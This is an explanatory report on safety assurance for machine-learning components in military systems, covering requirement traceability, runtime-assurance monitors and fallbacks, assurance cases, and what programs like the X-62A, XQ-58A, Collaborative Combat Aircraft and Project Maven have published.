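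The losses may also be concentrated in one condition. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 encounters took place at dusk, and the old version passed 380 of them. If the new version fails 60 of those 380 but passes 5 that the old version failed, it passes 325, and the pass rate at dusk drops from 95% to 81% while the overall rate goes up. The team can find this drop only if it keeps the result of every encounter for every version.

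Machine-learning researchers call the 200 lost cases negative flips. Many of them can come from retraining itself. To check, the team can train the old version again on the same data with a new random seed. If the retrained version gets 180 encounters wrong that the original got right, and 180 right that the original got wrong, the new images probably didn't cause most of the 200.

Researchers have reduced negative flips by training the new network to copy the old one's output wherever the old one was right, and by averaging the outputs of several networks, which takes more computing on the vehicle. Neither method eliminates them, so the program also needs to set a limit. For example, it could require that a new version fail no more than 0.5% of the encounters that the previous one passed, and none of those involving children. The program would then reject the update above, which fails 200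 of those 9,500 encounters, or 2.1%, despite its higher score.

### Keeping the records

Links to data and training records depend on knowing exactly which data and settings produced which weights. The usual method is to store every image once, give it a checksum, and define each dataset version as a list of checksums. A training record then identifies the list, the code version, the settings, the random seed and the resulting file. The team should keep the weights as well as the training record, because a second run with identical settings may not reproduce them exactly. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly.

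An AI bill of materials puts these records into a standard form that a contractor can deliver. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, to cover datasets, models and their origins. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for datasets and models. Lugo and Davis found that the guidance lacked a record connecting the data and the model to the software in the field, and a delivered list could supply much of that record. It would not show whether the data or the model was any good.

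The list may also be incomplete, because many detectors start from a network that someone else trained on internet photographs, and the buyer may never learn which ones. EASA lets an applicant with outside data declare a later stage as the origin if it explains how the source was managed before that. A defense program could adopt the same rule for purchased networks and record where its knowledge of the training data begins.

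Teams are unlikely to keep such records by hand for long. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) argues that purely manual certification is impractical because the models are complex and there is so much data. In its approach, each stage of the work generates evidence such as dataset documentation, a model configuration report, test results or monitoring logs. The approach is for low-criticality uses, but the vehicle team could adopt its record keeping without its approval process.

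The Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with the US Army's AI Integration Center to build a tool closer to defense needs, called MLTE (machine learning test and evaluation). It consists of a process and free software. The process begins with a negotiation card, a form that model developers, software engineers and the system's owner fill in together. The card covers the system's goals, the data, the computer the model will run on, and the performance the system needs. The team then tests the model, first alone and later under the conditions of the full system, and the software produces a report linking the results to the agreed qualities.

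MLTE gets people who rarely talk to each other to agree on the terms early, but it doesn't explain the weights any better than the other methods do. On the vehicle program, the data scientists might learn from the card that the army plans to drive at dusk before they collect a summer's worth of images at noon. The card is also a good place to record the 0.5% limit on lost encounters, because the parties can agree on it before anyone knows which encounters the next version will lose.

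## Can verified parts around the network make up for what cannot be traced inside it?

No matter how well the team keeps its records, the safety of people on the track depends on weights.bin. The team can change that by adding runtime assurance to the vehicle, with a verified monitor and a fallback. If these can keep people safe by themselves, the safety requirement no longer has to trace into the network.

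### How runtime assurance works

In the architecture that the Department of Defense describes in its February 2025 guidebook, the learned component runs beside a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module chooses in real time which of the two outputs the system uses. To build this into the supply vehicle, the team could add a laser range sensor, which measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a short monitoring program on a separate computer. The vehicle would then repeat these steps ten times a second:

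1. **Learned component:** The detector processes a camera image. If it reports nobody in the path, the vehicle's software proposes to keep driving.
2. **Monitor:** The monitoring program reads the latest laser scan and finds the nearest object in the path.
3. **Switching rule:** If the object is within 8 meters, the monitor overrides the proposal and sends a stop message.
4. **Fallback:** The brake controller applies the brakes fully and holds them until the path has been clear for two seconds.

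The 8 meters come from the stopping formula. An object can appear just after a scan, so the sensor may take 0.1 seconds to pick it up. The monitor needs up to another 0.1 seconds and the brakes 0.2, so the total delay can reach 0.4 seconds. At 20 km/h on a damp track, the vehicle travels 2.2 meters in that time and another 5.1 while braking, or about 7.4 meters in all.

The team also has to choose what to monitor. The Department of Defense suggests several questions for the decision module, such as whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. If the detector misses someone who isn't wearing a high-visibility vest, a monitor limited to these questions about the network could let the vehicle drive on, because the image can look normal and an empty list of boxes is the detector's most common output. The range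 sensor would still pick up the person, because it measures the distance to an obstacle and doesn't depend on the network.

### Moving the safety requirement

The most developed standard for this design comes from civil aviation. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which covers uncrewed aircraft, requires engineers to verify the monitor, the switch, the fallback and an "input manager" that checks incoming data. A safety assessment determines how rigorous this work must be. The complex component doesn't need the same assurance.

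ASTM sets out three steps: derive requirements for the runtime assurance parts, put them in the specification of the larger system, and verify them there. For the vehicle, the new requirements might be:

| ID | Requirement | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| RNG-1 | Ten times a second, the range sensor shall measure the distance to any object in the path at least 20 cm high and 20 cm wide, out to 12 meters. | Tests with dark and light boards at measured distances |
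| MON-1 | The monitor shall send a stop message within 0.1 seconds of receiving a scan that shows an object in the path within 8 meters. | Code review; bench test with recorded scans |
| MON-2 | The monitor shall send a stop message if it has received no valid scan for 0.2 seconds. | Bench test with the sensor unplugged |
| BCS-5 | The brake software shall obey the monitor's stop message regardless of any other command. | Code review; bench test |
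| BRK-3 | The brakes shall slow the loaded vehicle at 3 m/s² or more on damp gravel. | Instrumented runs on a track |

All five trace up to SYS-12 once the team adds the missing distance to it: the vehicle shall stop before striking a person who enters its path at least 8 meters ahead. A person is more than 20 cm high and wide, even lying down, so RNG-1 covers everyone without the team having to define a person in pixels. The stopping formula completes the argument that the vehicle will stop in time. Salay and Czarnecki proposed detecting obstacles instead of pedestrians, and here the vehicle does both.

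The range sensor also needs testing, but engineers can use physics to relate results at different distances. In clear air, the light returning from a board wider than the laser beam falls with the square of the distance. If the sensor can detect a dark board at 12 meters, it will receive (12/8)² = 2.25 times as much light from the same board at 8 meters.

The detector keeps a performance requirement because it still lets the vehicle slow down gently from 15 meters and give people more room. If it misses someone, the result should be a hard stop instead of a collision, so the team could lower the rate in DET-7 from 99.9% to, say, 95%, which takes 59 failure-free encounters to show instead of 2,995. But the team shouldn't lower the rate too far, because ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed component, and thick dust can blind the camera and the laser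 at the same time.

Retraining becomes less risky too. A new weights.bin doesn't affect the evidence for any of the five requirements in the table, as long as the monitor runs separately. The team still has to repeat the detection tests, but a weakness they miss is more likely to lead to lost time than to a death. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification among the benefits of the design.

### Stopping for bushes

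The vehicle will now stop for any bush that hangs over the track. Suppose it meets one such bush per kilometer, and a remote operator takes three minutes to check the camera and release the brakes. A 10-kilometer trip at 20 km/h takes 30 minutes without stops and an hour with them. Driving more slowly would reduce the number of stops, because at 10 km/h the vehicle needs only 2.4 meters to stop and the monitor would not have to react to anything beyond 3 meters. But driving the whole way at 10 km/h would also take an hour.

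If the team lets the monitor cancel a stop because the detector has classified an object as a bush, people's safety will depend on the network again. If the detector misclassified a crouching soldier in camouflage as a bush, the monitor would cancel the stop that should have saved the soldier.

ASTM recommends putting an acceptable false alarm rate in the larger system's specification. For the vehicle, this could be a limit on unnecessary stops per kilometer, traced separately to the delivery times the army needs. If the vehicle can't meet both this limit and SYS-12 on overgrown tracks, the army has to clear the tracks, accept slower deliveries or use a different vehicle there.

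In military use, stopping protects the person on the track but may endanger the cargo and any escort. An opponent who knew the rule could halt the vehicle with a cardboard box. The operator therefore needs a secure way to override the monitor, and the program office has to decide who may use it and when.

### What the demonstrations show

The US Air Force already uses a form of runtime assurance that doesn't involve neural networks. Its F-16s carry a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. ASTM gives this type of system as an example of runtime assurance, treating the pilot as the unverified component.

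Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a newer version on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 for trying out autonomous flight. Their method needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a formula h that is positive while the aircraft is within its limits, and a backup maneuver, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. The computer repeatedly simulates the backup maneuver from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin h that would remain. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

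command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup takes effect. λ rises from near 0 far from a limit, where the pilot flies normally, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. This handover avoids an abrupt switch, and the researchers proved that it keeps the modeled aircraft within its limits.

In September 2024, the system completed all 14 test points in five flights, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick against a limit of 4 g. The system enforced this limit by capping the command, which is enough in the simplified model, but the real aircraft still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and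 colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. Engineers therefore need a safety margin when they apply a proof about a model to a real machine. Even if the 14 test points were independent trials, 14 successes would show only that the success rate is at least about 81%, with 95% confidence, so the case for the system depends mainly on the mathematics.

A human pilot gave the commands in these flights. Demonstrations by Collins Aerospace come closer to the vehicle's situation. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes one in which a neural network planned how to avoid another aircraft and a conventional program prepared a backup plan. The monitor predicted where each plan would lead and selected one. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. In an earlier demonstration, partly funded by the Pentagon's research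 agency DARPA, a neural network taxied an aircraft. Collins reports that when engineers simulated a defect in the network, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the mechanism can contain faults its designers planted, but they don't provide a failure rate for normal use.

### When the monitor can't help

Runtime assurance works if engineers can define the unsafe state and the system can detect it without relying on the learned component and get out of it in time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, a 2022 paper, describes a system well suited to this approach. A neural network flies an aircraft in formation, while runtime assurance prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a set area. The researchers used a hazard analysis to identify the limits the monitor had to enforce.

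ASTM expresses the other two conditions as an overlap between sets:

coverage = (conditions where a monitor works) ∩ (conditions where a fallback works)

Engineers have to calculate this coverage and make sure that the system operates only within it. The supply vehicle can fall outside it in two ways, and some other tasks never come within it:

| Task | Can engineers write down the unsafe state? | Can they sense it independently? | Can the system escape in time? |
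|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a jet above a minimum altitude | Yes, in feet | Yes | Yes, by leveling off early |
| Stop for obstacles on damp gravel | Yes, in meters | Yes, with the range sensor | Yes, from 8 meters |
| Stop for obstacles in thick dust | Yes | No, because the dust scatters the laser light | Yes |
| Stop for obstacles on wet clay at 20 km/h | Yes | Yes | No, because stopping takes 9.9 meters |
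| Tell an ambulance from a military truck | No | Only with another recognition system | Depends on the mission |

The team can fix the wet clay case by limiting the vehicle to 15 km/h, so that it can stop in about 6 meters. But either someone has to know that the track is clay, or the team has to apply the lower limit everywhere.

The last row is much harder. Suppose the army uses a neural network to tell ambulances from military trucks in drone video, so that a commander can decide what to strike. The dangerous error is to label an ambulance as a military truck. A monitor could catch that error only if it could recognize ambulances itself, and nobody can write a specification for that in pixels either. The army can add simple rules that engineers can trace conventionally, such as no strikes within a set distance of a hospital and none without human approval, but these rules don't check the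 label. There may also be no safe fallback, since holding fire could leave troops under attack.

Cofer describes perception as a strength of neural networks but also the hardest function to verify. Runtime assurance helps with perception only when, as on the supply track, safety doesn't depend on knowing what the object is.

Even for a simpler task, the boundary between safe and unsafe states may depend on many quantities at once. In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense calls defining such a boundary and checking it in real time "a significant challenge".

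### One hard testing problem for another

The Department of Defense describes the choice as one between a system of systems that is difficult to test and a single component that is difficult to test. With runtime assurance, testers still have to measure the learned component's performance, and they also have to verify six other things:

| What testers must verify | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|
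| The monitor recognizes when to intervene | It stops for a person lying down in the rain |
| Switching in both directions is quick and reliable | The vehicle restarts only after the path is clear |
| The fallback does its job adequately | The loaded vehicle stops on a downhill slope |
| The parts don't interact harmfully | A sudden stop doesn't cause the next vehicle to run into it |
| A human fallback stays effective | The operator still looks carefully at the twentieth bush |
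| The power supply and cooling are sufficient | The second computer keeps working on a hot day |

A fallback can fail on a slope, for example. The stopping formula assumes level ground, but on a 10% downhill slope gravity reduces the braking deceleration from 3 to about 2 m/s². The stopping distance is then 9.9 meters, the same as on wet clay.

A fallback that moves the vehicle can also do harm. The Department of Defense describes a self-driving car that dragged a pedestrian during an "unnecessary and inappropriate maneuver". If the supply vehicle's fallback were to pull off the track, the team would have to show that nobody was standing beside it.

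Failures also become harder to diagnose, because a late delivery could be caused by the detector, the monitor, the operator or the way they work together. The Department of Defense wants testers to tell designers early what a planned monitor would add to the cost and schedule. But the monitor can also make testing safer, and the department expects that to allow more aggressive trials of the autonomous system.

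The extra testing is worth its cost for the supply vehicle because most of the added tests have written pass criteria and engineers can read the code behind them. For the ambulance classifier, the army would pay for the extra testing and still not have a monitor that can check the result.

### An argument that states its gaps

If no other part can take over a requirement, the team can still tell the official who approves the system exactly what it knows and what it doesn't. An assurance case does this with a structured argument in place of a complete chain of links. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A claim such as "the vehicle is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so they divide it into smaller claims until evidence bears directly on each one.

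They also record two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the claim happens to be true. For the detector at dusk, part of the case might read:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In light of 5 to 100 lux, the detector reports an upright person by a distance of 15 meters in at least 99% of encounters (DET-10). |
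| Evidence | In field series F-4, version 13 of weights.bin missed 1 person in 473 encounters. |
| Argument | The encounters were independent and represent dusk on the supply tracks, and the vehicle carries the same version. |
| Rebutting defeater | In a later exercise, the detector missed 3 of 20 people in rain ponchos. |
| Undercutting defeater | Series F-4 took place in one valley in summer. |
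| Gap with no remedy | Nobody can link DET-10 to particular weights or explain why the detector succeeds. |
| Decision | Allow driving at dusk only in dry weather, in summer and with the range sensor working. |

The missing link, which the entry "weights.bin" hid in the traceability table, has its own row here, next to the restrictions the program adopted because of it. An assurance case can also combine different kinds of evidence. The ordinary trace links for the monitor and brakes would support one claim, and the statistics for the detector would support another.

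Defense researchers have tried this approach under existing rules. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) considered a neural network controller difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria, so they applied assurance arguments to those criteria for a network with runtime assurance.

### The danger of arguing backward

An assurance case begins with the claim its writers hope to support, and by then the program may have spent years and a lot of money on the system. It is easy to collect evidence for a decision already made, and a neat diagram can make a weak argument look thorough.

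That happened with the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review of the accident found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork, and it missed the key dangers. An independent adviser approved the work when it should not have. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong.

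One accident doesn't show how often reviewers miss such flaws, and good measurements are scarce. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases without citing a detection rate for reviewers, though it warns that the cases take a lot of resources and that overall confidence in them is hard to judge. That confidence depends on how doubts about the individual claims are related. Suppose a case depends on ten claims, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is only about 60%. If the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to calculate confidence is still a research topic.

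A program can at least estimate how many flaws its reviewers have missed. Suppose two people review the case separately. The first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found. If the second reviewer's 10 flaws are also half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the two found 16, which leaves about 4. This is probably an underestimate, since flaws that are hard for one reviewer to notice are usually hard for the other too.

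Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. Before the field tests begin, the vehicle program could assign the counter-case to someone who doesn't report to the program manager. That person might ask for the tests to include encounters with people in ponchos.

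## What have defense programs reported?

The supply vehicle and its records are invented. The US military has published a lot about real programs' flights and missile shots, but much less about the requirements on learned components and the evidence behind them. A successful flight shows that a system can work, but outsiders can't tell from it which requirements the system met or how anyone checked. The most useful public accounts are about aircraft, and they describe the limits around the learned component in more detail than the component itself.

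### Learned agents in a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues tested their safety system with a human pilot on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Software agents trained with machine learning have also flown the aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents flew it in 12 tests between December 1 and 16, 2022. Some fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range for one of the laboratory's programs. Others practiced dogfighting (close-range air combat) for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program. In September 2023, ACE agents flew against a human pilot in a second F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

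Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) quotes Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, on the potential of machine learning in aviation. He also warned that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft under machine-learning control.

The school relied instead on the aircraft's "safety trips." This system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The school left the trips unchanged when it installed the agents. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every flight test had counted as low risk, meaning no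 riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

This is runtime assurance. The safety requirements can trace to the trips, much as SYS-12 traces to the supply vehicle's monitor. A new agent doesn't affect the evidence for the trips, so the team could change agents quickly. The laboratory says engineers could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Aerospace America reported that by 2023 they often changed software overnight and uploaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air.

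Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This is a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining can alter every weight in a network without changing a line of code, and Kohler doesn't separate the agents from the rest of the aircraft's software.

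Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that built the software connecting the agents to the aircraft, coordinated the changes for each flight test, including new agents, test points, control laws and onboard software. The laboratory presumably tracked which versions flew together, and that would be part of the record Lugo and Davis found missing from Pentagon guidance. The laboratory's public account doesn't include that record.

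The Pentagon named some of the requirements on the agents in a program update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). It reported that the team had trained and tested the agents for compliance with safety requirements, such as avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and ethical requirements, such as combat training rules and clear avenues of fire. The team did this "in advance of formal verification methods" for such systems. The quoted passage gives no thresholds, numbers of tests or pass rates, so the rule on avenues of fire might have been a requirement like DET-7, with a rate and a confidence level, or only a penalty in a reward function.

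Officials also reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is reassuring, but it does not include how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent. Trips per flight hour for each agent version would be much better evidence of how well the agents stayed within the limits.

By September 2026, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. It completed 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. If these were the only attempts and they were independent, 27 successes would support a success rate of at least 89%, with 95% confidence.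 If intercepts on the same flight always had the same outcome, there would be only eight independent trials, and the lower bound would fall to 69%.

### Weak points in the safety limits

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the preparations for flying a second aircraft, the large uncrewed XQ-58A, with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Bowers worked in the Air Force squadron that tested it, and Thomas worked at MIT. The first such flight was in July 2023. The Pentagon's binding test manual, which took effect the following year, doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

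Separate programs developed the XQ-58A aircraft and the AI agents that later flew it. The agents received the aircraft's state and safety limits, and sent commands for roll rate, throttle and g-force. Before the flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AI agents pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie*, their algorithms went through millions of hours of simulation, 10 flights on the X-62A, tests with the XQ-58A's hardware, and ground tests. These figures show how much testing was done, but not its results.

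The test team put protections in three places:

| Place | Protections |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Limiters keep each command between a minimum and a maximum. Automatic trips disable the agent if the aircraft exceeds a speed or altitude limit. |
| Agent | Training in simulation teaches the agent to stay within the limits. The agent disables itself if it exceeds them. |
| Test procedures | A remote pilot can disable the agent at any time and must do so if the aircraft exceeds a limit. The team discusses possible unsafe behavior beforehand. |

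Bowers and Thomas treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the protections would still work. They used STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for commands that are dangerous if given, withheld, given at the wrong time or stopped too soon. They found three weaknesses in 11 days of work over three sessions, including training.

The limiters checked each command separately, so they couldn't prevent dangerous combinations. For example, a hard pull on the controls is safe in level flight, but it can steer an upside-down aircraft toward the ground. The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so an agent could swing the aircraft back and forth more and more widely. Every limiter can pass its own test while the limiters together fail to meet the parent requirement. This is an ordinary traceability failure, which a reviewer can find without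 understanding the neural network.

The speed and altitude limits in the automatic trips were also hard to change. To test the trips, the team would have had to fly the aircraft to the real limits. With adjustable limits, it could have set a false floor thousands of feet higher and tested the trips there. The requirement on the trips was easy to write, but whoever wrote it had apparently not considered how testers would verify it, which NASA advises doing.

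The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent wasn't in control. This weakened the manual protections, which depend on a person noticing a problem in time.

Bowers and Thomas judged the protections "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's design was already fixed by the time of the analysis, so the team had to use test procedures to handle some problems. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing such an analysis during design. The X-62A tests in April 2026 may reflect similar thinking. According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the tests included improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set.

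The limits themselves can be hard to specify. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) is a hazard analysis of a network that flies in formation. One of its requirements for a proposed flight test is that the system shall assure safety for "reasonable lead aircraft dynamics", meaning the speed, turn rates and altitude of the aircraft it follows. A tester can't decide whether the system has passed until someone replaces "reasonable" with numbers.

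### Buying the mission software separately

The Air Force has begun to buy autonomous aircraft in quantity. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (Minadeo, 2026) reports that production contracts went to General Atomics for the YFQ-42A and Anduril for the YFQ-44A in June 2026. The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

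The program divides the software into flight autonomy, which performs the primary flight functions, and mission autonomy, which handles tactics. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, but another company can supply the mission autonomy. The two connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) lists as one benefit that adding a new capability affects airworthiness less. According to *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026), the service published the standard on July 28, 2026, and says that programs can now update mission software "without impacting airworthiness".

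The boundary between flight software and mission software is a sensible place to divide the trace links. Engineers can trace requirements on staying airborne to the flight software and its tests, and keep that evidence when the mission software changes. Separating the two has already allowed some fast changes. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* web page describes a YFQ-44A that switched from one company's mission software to another's during a single flight.

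Airworthiness covers only whether an aircraft can fly safely. The flight software can carry out a maneuver perfectly even if the mission software has picked the wrong aircraft to attack. Requirements on tactics and targets therefore need separate evidence. A standard interface can't provide that evidence, but it makes the evidence easier to collect, because testers can run two companies' software through the same scenarios on the same aircraft.

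The public evidence so far consists mainly of events. In February 2026, the Air Force announced that A-GRA worked on both aircraft, with mission software from two companies (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*). In July, a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target, and a YFQ-42A did the same in November. In October, an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). Several CCAs then flew in formation and carried out long-range air combat tactics under Shield AI's Hivemind software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

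Each event shows that something worked at least once, but one success in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%. The missile shots mostly provide evidence about weapon release, which doesn't require a learned component. Neither Minadeo nor the Air Force's descriptions of A-GRA specify which parts of the mission software are learned, so the events may reveal less about neural networks than the phrase "AI pilot" suggests.

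Both aircraft are due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December 2026. The Air Force told Minadeo that it would "provide limited details" afterwards, and declined to discuss the test plans or desired outcomes beforehand. Without knowing the desired outcomes, outsiders won't be able to compare the results with any requirement.

### Project Maven and the National Academies' study

Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video and other intelligence with AI, has been in the field longer. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, discuss its testing in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the Air Force. They report that one company working on Maven cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. Its system ran competing models on test data that the developers did not have.

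The study committee found that such tools still measured only a model's accuracy in isolation. For the supply vehicle, a tool like this could quickly produce the 98% result from TC-52, but it couldn't show whether the vehicle would stop. The Air Force had also gone outside the usual acquisition process to add Maven's models to a major intelligence system that was already fielded. When a model is added this way, the original specification is unlikely to contain a requirement for it to meet. Whoever writes one afterwards may be tempted to base it on what the model can already do.

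The committee concluded that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, testing and sustaining AI. Three of its observations bear directly on traceability:

- **Requirements:** Successful companies broke their AI requirements down with testing in mind. The committee's description of Air Force practice contains a confusing double negative, but the contrast suggests that the service wrote its requirements without considering how to test them.
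- **Data:** The Air Force had invested in making data easier to find, but lacked "any rigor or tooling" for creating, tracking and improving datasets. It would therefore have struggled to keep the links from requirements to data and training records.
- **Fielded units:** The units that would operate the AI had no staff or equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify a model.

The committee looked to NVIDIA's work on self-driving cars for better practice. NVIDIA builds a risk model from a product specification, derives functional requirements from the risk model, and divides them into pieces small enough to verify. This approach is limited when several neural networks do the same job. If each of two networks misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million. But if they fail in the same situations, both could miss the same one in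 1,000. The committee knew of no technology for analyzing such shared failures, so a team can't multiply the two rates to show that it meets a requirement.

The committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that a system with critical duties needs a new operational test before each substantive update. Based on experience with Maven, it expected that later versions would usually need shorter tests. Shorter tests may be reasonable for a program with a large library of stored test cases, but even a small retraining can affect any part of the system's behavior.

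Some of these findings are out of date. In 2023, the test office had no formal guidance on AI, and one of its officials told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be". The binding manual and the guidebooks have since filled that gap, but they are not evidence that Air Force programs now track their datasets. The committee also relied heavily on briefings from officials and companies, so its findings are not an audit of individual programs' records.

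### Early advice on contracts

A program office can get records from a contractor only if the contract requires them. The contract data requirements list (CDRL) names the documents the contractor must deliver. Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center, proposed adding an AI development plan to this list in an early paper on the subject, *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (2022).

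The advice came from a two-year project for the Navy's weapons safety office. The researchers built a mock program in which two robots delivered packages, and software planned their routes based on weather, crime and other conditions. They wrote the requirements, code and training data themselves, and noted the questions a buyer should ask at each stage. The resulting plan has five parts:

1. a justification for using AI
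2. a report on best practices, including how the training data represent real operations
3. a report on measurements
4. a report on readiness for testing
5. tables of missing and sparse classes in the data

In the justification, the contractor has to explain why conventional software would not work and why the AI needs as much autonomy as it has. It also has to document whether a person or conventional software can check the AI's output. If not, it should describe the AI's weaknesses and expected success rate, and say whether outsiders will review the data. For the supply vehicle, answering these questions would have led the contractor to consider the laser range sensor before anyone trained a detector. Nagy also advises against machine learning when the training data contain every case that can occur, because ordinary code can then handle them all.

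Nagy considers training data the "Achilles heel" of AI acquisition. Simulated data are a particular concern because unrealistic background noise can make a model perform poorly in the field. The Air Force had the same worry about its X-62A agents and flew them partly to learn how real flights differed from the simulator.

Nagy's test for what counts as AI is too broad, though. A function is a candidate if engineers built it from approximate data, such as an average speed. The 8-meter limit in the vehicle's monitor comes from a single approximate figure for braking on damp gravel, so the contractor might have to write an AI justification for a formula that anyone can check. A program that borrows the plan should narrow this definition and add a table linking each requirement on the learned component to its data, model version and test results.

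### Why is there so little on requirements?

None of these accounts contains a verification matrix or SysML model for a fielded learned component. MITRE's addition to the Army vehicle model was a research example. A program may have published such a record somewhere less prominent, and programs may hold many more that are unpublished.

Secrecy explains some of the gaps. Officials refused to disclose how often the ACE agents won their dogfights, citing national security. An opponent could also use a list of the slices where a component performs poorly to plan an attack. But a program could remove the numbers from a verification matrix and still show that each requirement has a threshold, a test set and a result. Bowers and Thomas published specific weaknesses in an aircraft's safety mechanisms, so secrecy doesn't prevent all publication on the subject.

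Contractors may own the missing records. The companies competing to supply CCA mission software have good reason to protect their training data and test results. Seif and colleagues reported that the Department of Defense often doesn't receive such evidence from contractors. The government owns the A-GRA interface, but that doesn't by itself give it rights to the software that connects to it.

It is also possible that some programs never made the records. The most direct evidence for this covers the period up to 2023, when the National Academies found that the Air Force lacked tools for tracking datasets. As an experimental program, ACE also had little reason to link requirements to anything inside an agent, because the safety trips and the pilot on board protected the aircraft without such links.

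That excuse is weaker for an aircraft in production. Since December 2024, programs under the Pentagon's test manual have had to include data cards and model cards in their test strategies for the kinds of AI the manual covers. An auditor with access to classified and proprietary files could check whether the CCA program has these cards, and whether each requirement on a learned component has a threshold and a test result. The auditor could publish how many requirements have both without revealing the files' contents.
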